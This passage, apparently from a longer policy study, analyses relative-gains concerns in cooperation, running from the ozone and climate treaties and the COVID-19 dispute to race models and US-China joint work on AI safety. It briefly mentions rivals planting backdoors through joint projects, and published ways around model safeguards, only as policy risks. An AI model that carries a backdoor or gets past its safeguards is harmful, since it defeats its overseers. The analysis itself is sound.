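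By 1943 concern about relative gains gave the Western Allies a reason to invade soon. The Red Army was advancing, and further delay might have left it in control of much more of Europe. That August Roosevelt told his commanders he wanted Western troops to be ready to reach Berlin as early as the Russians. Rivalry could therefore help explain the decision to invade in 1944, but so could loyalty to an ally and the fact that the Allies by then had more ships and trained men.

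The leaders settled the matter at Tehran at the end of 1943. Roosevelt and Churchill committed to invading France the following spring. In return, Stalin promised to attack in the east at about the same time and to join the war against Japan once Germany had lost. The second promise worked as a side payment, since Japan concerned the Americans much more than it did him. He kept both promises, but before he entered the war against Japan he obtained further concessions at Yalta in February 1945, including the Kuril Islands and a naval base in China. The bargain helped the Allies win the war, but it also strengthened the Soviet Union, a future rival, in Asia.

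## What changes when one state is held responsible

In the unequal example, B wanted a deal more than A did because B had more to lose. Now suppose that each state would again lose 100 units in an AI catastrophe, but that A's companies created most of the danger. A's past conduct does not change the benefit of joint action, which is still 10 for each state, or the total cost of the two safety measures, which is still 12. But if B thinks A caused three-quarters of the danger, B may expect A to cover three-quarters of that cost.

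| | A's benefit | A's cost | A's gain | B's benefit | B's cost | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B is more exposed** | 7 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| **B blames A, and A pays more** | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

Exposure affects the benefits and responsibility affects the costs, but the gains are the same with these numbers, so A turns down either deal if its k is above 1/6. The two cases differ in how easily the states can fix this. When B was more exposed, it could pay A 3 units, and both would gain 4. If B blames A, the same payment would return the extra 3 units B had asked A to contribute, and many of B's citizens would see it as a reward for the culprit.

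### Blame as a bargaining tool

With equal exposure, neither state acts without a deal. If neither cares about the gap in gains, each should accept any share of the bill below 10, so A might pay anything between 2 and 10. Self-interest doesn't determine where in that range they settle, so each state looks for a principle that does. B benefits from "the polluter pays", and A benefits from "everyone pays the same".

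States can also choose how to measure responsibility. The United States has emitted about a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since the industrial revolution, and China about 15%. In recent years, though, China has emitted nearly a third of the annual total and the United States about an eighth. Chinese negotiators prefer to cite the cumulative figures, and American negotiators the annual ones.

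A may suspect that B's complaint is about power. If A pays 9 and B pays 3, B gains 6 relative to A, and if A's share takes the form of slower growth or delayed technology, A may end up weaker as well as poorer. A could conclude that B intended this. The suspicion is sometimes justified, but it is also convenient, because a government that accuses its rival of trying to hold it back can avoid discussing the harm it did.

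Admitting responsibility can invite further claims. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, the United States agreed that rich countries had a special leadership role because of their wealth and expertise, but put on record that it accepted no liability. A state that pays because it is able to help, rather than because it is guilty, spends the same amount without committing itself to compensating everyone else it may have harmed.

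A state blamed for a common threat still has bargaining power, because the state that causes most of the danger is usually the one whose restraint the others most need. It can ask for something in return for that restraint, even if the others find this unfair.

### Why developing countries joined the ozone treaty

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, industrial countries had released most of the CFCs in the atmosphere, but demand for refrigerators was growing in developing countries. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In a master's dissertation, *Understanding the problem of relative gains in international climate change negotiations*, Orgland (2020) notes that a country lost this special treatment if it used more than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person a year.

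At the limit of 0.3 kg each, China's 1.1 billion people could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, slightly more than the United States used in 1986. The grace period was a concession to fairness, but on its own it could have undone much of the benefit of the industrial countries' cuts. It also failed to satisfy China and India, which at first stayed out. India's environment minister told a conference in London in 1989 that help with the cost would not be charity, because rich countries themselves believed that the polluter should pay.

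In 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund, to which industrial countries contribute. It pays the extra costs developing countries face in giving up chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as refitting a refrigerator factory to use a different coolant. The fund began with $160 million for three years and a promise of up to $80 million more if China and India joined the Montreal Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

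The fund also corrected an uneven gain. Companies in rich countries made most of the substitutes, so without the fund, poorer countries would have paid those companies to solve a problem that rich countries had caused. To reassure the contributors, governments wrote into the treaty that the fund set no precedent for other environmental problems.

In the example, A would lose by such generosity, because paying for both measures would cost it 12 and bring it only 10. The United States had much more to gain from protecting the ozone layer. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an official estimate that the protocol's controls would cost the country $21 billion. Even if no other country had taken part, they would have brought Americans benefits of more than $1.3 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. The United States therefore had reason to act alone, and a few hundred million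 dollars was little to pay to bring in countries whose emissions might otherwise have cancelled out its efforts.

Trade restrictions discouraged free riding. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the protocol and later to stop selling to them, so a country that stayed out would lose both customers and suppliers. Suppose that in the equal example a state that does nothing while the other acts loses 2 units of trade. That loss cuts its payoff from 5 to 3, below the 4 it would get by joining in, and so turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

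The penalty has to be larger between rivals. Just over 1 is enough if k is 0, but it has to exceed 3.5 if k is 1, because a state that holds back also gains relative to a rival that bears the burden alone. The restrictions also helped with relative gains by making it harder for a non-member's factories to take over markets that members had given up.

Cheating continued under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The charge was hard to dismiss as propaganda because it rested on measurements of the air. Orgland considers the case a sign that compliance is "questionable at best", but after the discovery became public, China tightened its inspections and emissions fell again.

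### How the climate talks divided countries into two groups

Under the 1992 climate convention, states agreed to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The phrase allows for two reasons to contribute, having caused the problem and being able to help, but does not say how to weigh them. According to Oxford Climate Policy, developing countries had also demanded an article saying that developed countries should take the lead. An annex to the convention listed the developed countries by name and did not include China or India.

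In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on binding emissions cuts, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution introduced by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The senators opposed any agreement that either required industrial countries to cut emissions without commitments from developing countries in the same period, or would seriously harm the American economy. The demand about developing countries looks like concern for relative gains, while the economic condition is about America's own losses.

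The Kyoto Protocol did not meet the senators' demand. According to IRIS (2018), a French research institute, ratification would have required the United States to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level, while China had no obligation. A table in Barrett's *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (1998) projected that American emissions would instead rise to 4% above that level by 2000. Yet no rival had dictated the American target. *Politicization Conflicts in Global Climate Governance* recounts that, in the final hours of the negotiations, developed countries wrote down their own targets and handed them to the secretariat without further joint discussion.

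Why did the American delegation accept terms that the Senate had already ruled out? Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2012), in *Why the United States Did Not Become a Party to the Kyoto Protocol*, put three explanations to 26 American, German and Norwegian participants and observers:

- The delegations mistakenly thought the Senate was bluffing.
- The Europeans preferred an ambitious agreement without the Americans to a weaker one with them.
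- The Clinton administration had given up on ratification and mainly wanted to look friendly to the climate.

The interviewees gave most support to the last of these. If they were right, the treaty is weak evidence of what the United States would have accepted in a serious bargain.

President Clinton said he would not send the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate without "meaningful participation" by key developing countries. George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, complaining that it exempted China and India. Grieco's defensive positionalist might make such complaints, but so might a state with no concern for relative gains (a k of 0). From an American point of view, the treaty resembled the outcome in which A acts and B does not, which gives A −1 and B 5, and A would refuse that because of its own loss, even if it ignored B's gain.

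Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion from estimates that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it only $12 billion in benefits. Later estimates of climate damage are much higher, and he does not suggest that every official relied on a formal calculation. But the contrast with ozone was large enough to influence people who had never seen the figures.

Kyoto also offered poorer countries a kind of side payment. Under its Clean Development Mechanism, a company in a rich country could pay for a project that cut emissions in a developing country and count the reduction towards its own country's target. China became the largest host of these projects. The projects made cuts cheaper for the buyer, but money for wind farms also strengthened Chinese industry. In *Neoclassical realism and international climate change politics*, Purdon (2014) argues that climate policy transfers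 can raise concerns about relative gains, so some states prefer to keep their resources at home for future needs.

By about 2006 China was emitting more than the United States, yet it remained in the group of countries with no binding climate targets. Orgland contrasts this with the Montreal Protocol, under which a country could lose its special treatment by using too much of the ozone-depleting chemicals. The climate exemption gave the countries in the group a shared reason to defend it, even after some of them had become rich.

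When the United States left the Kyoto Protocol, Russia gained leverage over the other industrial countries because it was also a large polluter. The protocol could take effect only if the industrial countries that ratified it had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The American share was 36% and Russia's about 17%, so without either country the total could reach only about 47%. Russian diplomats used this leverage to obtain lenient terms, and the protocol took effect in 2005 after Russia ratified it.

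### From assigned cuts to national pledges

*Paris Agreement on Climate Change* describes how the Obama administration promoted a different system, in which each country would set its own pledge and report on its progress. Other governments had rejected such a plan at Copenhagen in 2009. American officials wanted to avoid new legal obligations, which the Senate would have had to approve. They tried to win over a small group of important countries, including China.

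In November 2014 the American and Chinese presidents announced their climate plans together. The United States would cut its emissions by 26 to 28% from the 2005 level by 2025, and China's emissions would stop rising around 2030. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement a year later, with an understanding between China and the United States at its centre, as Shum (2016) puts it. Countries could make pledges without first agreeing on who was to blame. When they adopted the agreement, they also stated that its article on climate losses gave no basis for liability or compensation.

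This made the agreement easier to join but did little to stop free riding, because a state that pledges little or misses a large pledge faces no penalty like Montreal's trade ban. *The Realist Case for Climate Change Cooperation*, which the Center for American Progress published as the Paris conference opened, argued that the danger now outweighed any gap in relative gains, and that the United States should ally with other threatened countries as it would against a hostile state.

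President Trump did not accept this reasoning. When he announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, he described it as "other countries gaining a financial advantage over the United States" and complained that China could increase its emissions for years. Few leaders have expressed concern about relative gains so openly. But Trump had also called climate change a hoax, and a government that sees little danger expects no large benefit from cooperation to outweigh a rival's advantage. The United States rejoined under President Biden in 2021 but left again in January 2026, the same month Trump ordered its withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention.

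### Blame during the COVID-19 pandemic

In 2020 the United States and China argued about blame for COVID-19 while it was still spreading, whereas ozone and climate negotiators had argued about damage built up over decades. In May of that year, Christensen (2020) wrote in *A Modern Tragedy* that both governments had at first mismanaged the pandemic and that their accusations had so far wasted historic opportunities to tackle a common threat together.

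In March a spokesman for China's foreign ministry suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Within days Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus". The G7 foreign ministers then failed to issue a joint statement because the United States insisted on the term "Wuhan virus". The UN Security Council took until July to support a worldwide ceasefire during the pandemic, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization (WHO).

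In both cases, the argument over blame directly delayed or prevented a joint declaration. It is harder to say how many deaths the quarrel caused. In November 2020, Christensen concluded that the two countries' failure to cooperate had increased suffering in both, according to Columbia University's Weatherhead East Asian Institute (2020). This is plausible, but much of the suffering also resulted from each government's domestic decisions.

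The United States and China were rivals before the pandemic. They had been fighting a trade war since 2018, and the main American public health agency had cut its staff in China from 47 to 14 in the two years before the outbreak. *COVID-19 and the Reification of the US-China "Cold War"* (2020) describes the pandemic as one of several factors that widened the rift. A health crisis between friendlier governments might have produced fewer accusations.

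Blame did the most harm to the exchange of information. On 11 January 2020, a team led by the Chinese scientist Zhang Yongzhen published the genome of the Covid-19 virus, which let laboratories everywhere start work on tests and vaccines. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification". In 2021, after a WHO team visited Wuhan, China rejected a plan for a second inquiry that included checks on laboratories there. WHO advisers reported in 2025 that they still lacked data they had requested from China, including genetic sequences from early patients.

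China had a record of hiding bad news long before 2020, but the accusations over the pandemic gave it another reason to do so. The state of Missouri sued China over the pandemic and in 2025 won a judgment of about $24 billion. In the earlier example, two states traded incident reports, and each gained 5 units from the other's report and lost 1 by sending its own, for a net gain of 4. If they expect lawsuits and sanctions to raise that loss to 6, each ends up 1 unit worse off and the exchange stops. The same might happen with AI incidents if rivals used reports of them to justify lawsuits and sanctions.

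A demand for facts can also provoke retaliation. After Australia called in April 2020 for an independent inquiry into how the pandemic began, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine and restricted other imports. China described these as ordinary trade measures, but many Australians concluded from the timing that they were a punishment. Governments needed this information to prevent another pandemic, but China treated the request for evidence as an attack on its standing.

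### Whether relative gains explain the record

In *Patterns of International Cooperation and the Explanatory Power of Relative Gains*, Frank Grundig (2006) tested the relative-gains argument on several of these problems. He modelled many states that care about relative gains and can provide a benefit from which they cannot exclude anyone. He built a comparable model for trade, where states can keep the benefits from outsiders. He then worked out how the expected level of cooperation changed under different conditions. The models predicted more cooperation on trade and ozone than on climate.

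Grundig found that pattern in the record, where states cooperated much less on climate than on either of the other two issues. After reviewing alternative explanations, he concluded that neorealism explains problems like global warming and that scholars cannot ignore the role of power.

The result for trade fits the earlier argument that two partners can both gain on the states they leave out. Ozone is more puzzling, because a healthy ozone layer is as much a public good as a stable climate. Grieco's formula suggests one reason for the difference. If a state pays 6 to protect everyone, the others finish 6 ahead of it. When the protection is worth 60 to each state, the state will still pay unless its k is above 9. When the protection is worth 7, a k of just over 1/6 is enough to stop it from paying. Concern about relative gains should therefore obstruct measures more when their cost is high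 relative to their benefit.

But cost alone would produce the same ranking, because a state with a k of 0 would also rather bear a cost of 6 for a benefit of 60 than for a benefit of 7. The three cases also differ in other ways. Governments can respond to a broken trade agreement with tariffs, but they cannot deny a stable climate to a country that breaks a climate agreement. With only three cases, even a careful review of the alternatives leaves several explanations possible.

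Other scholars, including Vezirgiannidou (2008) in *The Kyoto Agreement and the pursuit of relative gains*, have applied the idea to Kyoto itself. Orgland compares the Montreal, Kyoto and Paris agreements and finds that the climate treaties do not address relative-gains concerns. He expects the problem to grow as American dominance fades, which agrees with Lieshout's view that states become more sensitive to relative gains as they approach equality. However, Orgland relies heavily on the treaties' wording, and uneven obligations in a text do not show why a government objected to them.

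Substitutes and domestic interests explain a good deal of the contrast between ozone and climate. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, so American companies had already found alternatives for that use. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. No single product could replace coal and oil in the 1990s. Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state whose miners stood to lose their jobs whatever China did. Aklin and Mildenberger found something similar about climate politics in general.

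A later agreement helps to separate these explanations. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment. The amendment was meant to limit climate change, but substitutes were available, the Multilateral Fund was already working and American manufacturers supported the amendment. The United States had to begin its cuts in 2019, while China only had to freeze its use in 2024 and has until 2045 to finish its reductions, nine years longer than the United States.

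In September 2022 senators approved this deal by 69 votes to 27, although relations with China were far worse than in 1997. This suggests that they did not care mainly about who gained more. They had first voted 96 to 0 to have the government propose ending China's status as a developing country under the treaty. China's easier terms clearly bothered them, but most accepted those terms when the measure was cheap and American companies stood to profit.

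## Whether joint work on AI safety shifts the balance of power

Two states that face the same danger can still gain unequally from a deal to reduce it, because working together may make one of them stronger. In the equal example, each state would lose 100 units in an AI catastrophe, and each gains 4 from joint action. Suppose B's engineers also learn things from the joint measure that A's engineers already knew, and this moves an advantage worth 3 units from A to B. A then gains 1 and B gains 7. These are the same payoffs that unequal exposure produced, so A again refuses if its k is above 1/6.

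The gap is harder to close this time because B's extra gain is capability, which could help it win a conflict of the kind in Powell's model. B can transfer 3 units to A so that each gains 4, but A cannot take back what B's engineers have learned. If that knowledge turns out to be worth 10 rather than 3, A ends up with −3 and B with 11.

A graver danger makes A less likely to refuse joint action, though perhaps by less than the earlier examples suggested. If each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, joint action is worth 94 to each before the transfer. After it, joint action is worth 91 to A and 97 to B, so A refuses only if its k is above 15. But advances that make AI more dangerous could also make knowledge about it more valuable. If the transfer is worth 30 instead of 3, A gains 64 and B gains 124, and a k of just over 1 is enough for A to refuse.

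### What happens to safety in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 beats a team with 0.7 and 0.6, but has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

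A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's project succeeds. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who builds the AI, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both start at complete safety, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. The extra risk lowers that payoff by only half as much, because the risk matters only if the team wins. Both teams therefore cut safety until it reaches 0.5, where winning is worth half of what it was. Neither team has become more likely to win, and the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

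The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. A wider range of capability makes it safer, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. More competitors usually make it more dangerous, and with five teams the 50% in the first row rises to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

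When each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If a joint project helped the rival close half the gap, the leader would choose 0.3, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 70%. A government could therefore have a reason to keep its lead even if it does not want to dominate anyone. This argument holds only if the race continues, because the teams in the model cannot agree to stop.

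Enmity resembles k, but it also depends on what a state would lose if its rival won. Suppose a successful AI is worth 10 to the state that builds it and 8 to the other. To a state with a k of 0, losing is worth 8/10 of winning, so its enmity is 0.2. With a k of 1, winning is worth 12 and losing 6, so its enmity is 0.5. With a k of 4, losing is worth nothing and its enmity is 1. A state that cared only about its own welfare would also have an enmity of 1 if it expected the winner to conquer it and leave it with nothing, so we can't tell from high enmity alone whether a state cares about relative gains or fears conquest.

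### Whether knowing a rival's strength makes a race safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a measure of decisiveness, which sets how much a lead improves a state's chances. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 98% if it is 20.

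More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to improve a state's chances of winning. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. If rivals learn that they are far apart, the weaker one may give up and the stronger one can be careful, but if they learn that they are close, both may cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the added danger between close rivals outweighs the added safety between distant ones only when decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, public knowledge becomes the riskier condition once decisiveness passes 6.

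They illustrate this with missiles and satellites. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have prevented some of the rush. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly proved that the rivals were closely matched, and it set off the space race. They give only one historical example for each combination of conditions, so the examples show how the mechanism could work but do not test it.

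Rival states that compare AI test results could calm a race or intensify it, because the results would show how capable each side's models are. Openness is probably safer early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work. It becomes riskier when both sides can see what remains to be done and think a few months will settle the outcome.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both become less careful. This is free riding, and it fits AI well because both rivals run powerful models, whoever is ahead.

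The results in both papers also depend on several other assumptions. States choose their safety levels once and cannot bargain, a disaster harms everyone equally, and a state can become more capable only by taking more risk. Each unit of safety also slows a state down by a fixed amount, although much of the purpose of joint research is to reduce that slowdown. If a shared discovery halved it, both teams in the first case in the table, where capabilities are unknown, would choose complete safety, and the risk would fall from 50% to zero. So in these models, cooperation can be dangerous if it narrows a lead, but it can also reduce risk by making safety slow teams down less.

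### Which kinds of cooperation strengthen a rival

Most projects do more than one of these things. The table sorts the main forms of cooperation by what a rival might gain from them besides safety.

| Form of cooperation | Possible side effect | A way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | The rival learns about weak points | Repair the fault before reporting it |
| Evaluation methods | The rival learns about weapons or about ways to draw out hidden abilities | Share general testing software but not weapons-related tests |
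| Safety techniques | The rival's models become more useful | Choose techniques that do little for performance |
| Verification | Inspectors learn about chips, sites and defences | Restrict what the instruments can measure |
| Limits on development | The rival gets time to catch up | Stop both states for the same period |

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identified four ways in which joint work on AI safety could harm a state. It could advance the most capable systems everywhere, help a rival more than the state itself, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or let a rival plant a backdoor (a hidden weakness it can use later). The first can occur without the second. If a joint project improves both states' models by the same amount, it creates no gap for k to multiply, but it may increase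 the danger it was meant to reduce.

They judged that rivals could share verification research and protocols for good practice more easily than testing exercises or infrastructure such as computing power. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know. Rivals could, for example, agree on what counts as an AI incident and which incidents to report without revealing any actual incidents.

The incident reports are more sensitive. Databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that non-public incidents may matter just as much. Anyone who reads a report of a way around a model's safeguards can use it to attack that model until the developer fixes the fault. Delaying the report until then protects the developer but leaves other countries exposed to the same fault for longer.

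Evaluation methods range from harmless to highly sensitive. Britain and Singapore have each published general software for testing models, and Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in sharing such tools. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is more sensitive, because a good test contains knowledge about building such a weapon. Similarly, a state that wants to test whether AI could bring down its power grid has to describe the grid.

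Some safety techniques directly improve performance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Developers use it partly to make models refuse harmful requests, but it has also made chatbots far more useful. A method that only stopped a system from copying itself without permission would be safer to share with a rival. It is often hard to know in advance whether a safety discovery will also improve performance.

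Verification means checking a state's claim, for instance that it used no more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. Research on verification methods reveals little about how to build better AI. However, designing a mechanism built into chips may require detailed knowledge of those chips, and anyone who helps design it could add a backdoor that hides later cheating. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw.

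Limits on development affect the balance of power most directly, and the effect depends on how the states write the rule. Suppose A's best system scores 100 on some scale, B's scores 80, and each improves by 10 points a month. If both stop for two months, A is still 20 points ahead. If they instead agree that nobody may go above 100, B catches up in two months. A therefore has far more reason to reject the second rule, though the two sound equally fair. Even the first could shift power if B used the pause to build data centres or steal A's methods.

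RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that American help in making Chinese AI safer might also make it more capable. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and work on risk management protocols or incident reporting. Casper and Mindermann think rivals could share much of what they learn from safety research without giving up much. The two views are closer than they look, since neither favors sharing everything and both would start with work that does little for capability.

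### Where American and Chinese documents agree

Rivals also need to want the same kind of cooperation. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents in their original languages and rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
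|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Unreliable systems, too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
| **Moderate** | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, models nobody can explain | Evaluations, adversarial testing, external audits, licensing |
| **Weak** | Privacy | Information disclosure, risk assessments, input controls, liability |

Most of the strong agreement is about the ordinary quality of AI products, where cooperation would have few side effects but would also do little to prevent a catastrophe. The documents list some of the same risks from dangerous capabilities but treat them differently. The question in American documents is whether a model makes it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon than it would be without AI. A test by a Chinese state-linked institute grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography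 as forbidden content, though a later version moved them to a category of red lines. Loss of human control came up much more often in the American documents.

The weak overlap includes information disclosure and input controls, which cover the ingredients of a model, such as data and computing power. An exchange of incident reports or a limit on training would need something close to these. Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people, which makes the agreement they found more credible than a joint communiqué. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and many of the American passages came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, so that agreement may no longer hold.

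### When the United States shared nuclear safety technology

The United States faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from detonating a weapon. Americans had a strong interest in Soviet weapons having such locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed them.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist and one of Siddiqui's co-authors, studied American decisions about such transfers in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic idea of the locks with the Soviet Union, its main enemy. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked, but later ones were built so deep into the weapon that explaining them meant revealing part of its design. The United States did not give the locks to China in the 1990s or to Pakistan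 after 2001, although it helped Pakistan with guards, training and equipment.

In Ding's account, states can rarely transfer complex safety technology through documents alone. Their specialists have to work together for a long time, which they do only if they trust each other. American and Russian weapons scientists had built such ties by the 1990s, and their cooperation went much further. The state receiving help may also be distrustful. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks would contain a backdoor for disabling their weapons.

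The Soviet case counts against the view that states never help a rival become safer. It is weaker evidence against Grieco's argument, because the lock gave the Soviet Union little it could use to gain on the United States. The later cases also differ in more than the technology, since Russia in the 1990s was poor and comparatively friendly while China was rising. Concern about relative gains would therefore have predicted much the same pattern.

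If Ding is right, avoiding technical contact has a long-term disadvantage. RAND also recognises this, and argues that later cooperation may depend on engagement now. Some of the nuclear contacts between the United States and China have since lapsed. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

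### Why inspection can reveal too much

An agreement to limit AI would need checking, and checking can help a rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why states so seldom limit their arms. A state can prove compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but states refuse because the inspectors would also see things that help an enemy.

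An arms control deal therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose B would gain 20 by cheating undetected and lose 10 if A caught it. B is then deterred only if the chance of detection exceeds two-thirds. If inspectors thorough enough to achieve that would also learn how to disable B's data centres, no level of inspection works for both states. If undetected cheating would gain B only 5, any chance of detection above one-third is enough, and lighter inspections might suffice.

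Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, neither would be worse off militarily than without the deal, and both would save the cost of arming.

In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count from outside, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Most agreements between the superpowers during the Cold War also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

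These arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, but fear of inspection did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Governments also have an incentive to cite espionage when they simply don't want a limit.

The problem is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick, easy to mistake for civilian work, or close to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman say cyber weapons are harder to limit than warships for this reason. AI falls somewhere in between. Large data centres are visible from space, so rivals could probably check compliance with a limit on their number without anyone's permission. But rivals could not see from outside what a data centre is running, and a forbidden training run may look like ordinary commercial computing. An inspector allowed inside might also see chip designs, security systems, customers' data and military projects.

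This is why technical work on verification matters. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let others fly over their territory with cameras whose resolution the treaty fixed. A device that reported only how much computing power a training run had used would similarly limit what a state revealed. Bucknall and colleagues describe such methods as being at an early stage, and the devices would have to withstand tampering by the state that owned the chips.

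### Whether a joint laboratory would remove the race

Some scholars think the rivals should share advanced AI itself instead of guarding against side effects. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), an article on the legal website Lawfare, proposes a laboratory run jointly by the United States and China, with a chief executive from each country and equal shares of control and profit. The laboratory would build the world's best systems and give both countries access at the same time, so neither could surprise the other with a decisive lead. American chip export controls have the opposite aim. The proposal does not involve handing over the models that companies already have.

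Goldstein and Salib compare AI competition to a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at the beginning, might sensibly run, but two runners who both start at the beginning should agree to cancel the race. They argue that when a Chinese company appeared to have caught up in 2025, the United States therefore had more reason to seek a truce and less reason to race harder.

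Suppose each state values winning the race at 60, losing at −100 and cancelling at 0. At even odds, racing has an expected value of −20, so both states prefer to cancel. But a leader with a 90% chance of winning can expect 44 from racing. A state should cancel only if it puts its chance of winning below 62.5%. If the race also has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that both states value at −100, that threshold rises to about 78%. The shared danger makes cancelling more attractive, but the leader can still expect about 15 from racing.

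The leader therefore gives up the most, and Goldstein and Salib concede that a state far enough ahead may be right to race. In this example, the laggard expects to lose about 87 if the race continues. If it paid the leader 51 to cancel the race, each would end up 36 better off than by racing. Equal shares in the laboratory include no such payment. Giving the leader more of the profit or more votes would answer the objection better, but the laggard would then have to agree in writing to remain permanently in second place.

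Race models differ on how much a small step ahead matters when states are level. Goldstein and Salib argue that it is worth little, because large leads bring disproportionately large rewards. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that it matters most then, because it is most likely to decide who wins. Goldstein and Salib's view suits a contest in which advantages build up gradually, while Emery-Xu and colleagues' assumption suits a race with a finish line, such as the first system able to improve itself rapidly. If there is a finish line, the best time for a truce is when states are nearly tied, which is also when failing to reach one is most dangerous.

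A joint laboratory would also have to stay ahead of every secret project, or the race would continue outside it. Goldstein and Salib admit that each country would suspect the other, and they point to New START, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces until relations collapsed over Ukraine. They are right that the two states would need to watch only the best systems, which probably require conspicuous industrial sites. But to prove that it has no hidden system better than the shared one, each government would have to give the other access to the places it most wants to protect. Staff could also take what they learned back to national projects, which would benefit the country that knew less at the start.

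Sharing a model does not give countries equal power, because a country with three times as many advanced chips can run three times as many copies. That might reassure the leader of the country with more chips, but it would also give the other country a reason to keep adding chips, so competition could move from models to chips.

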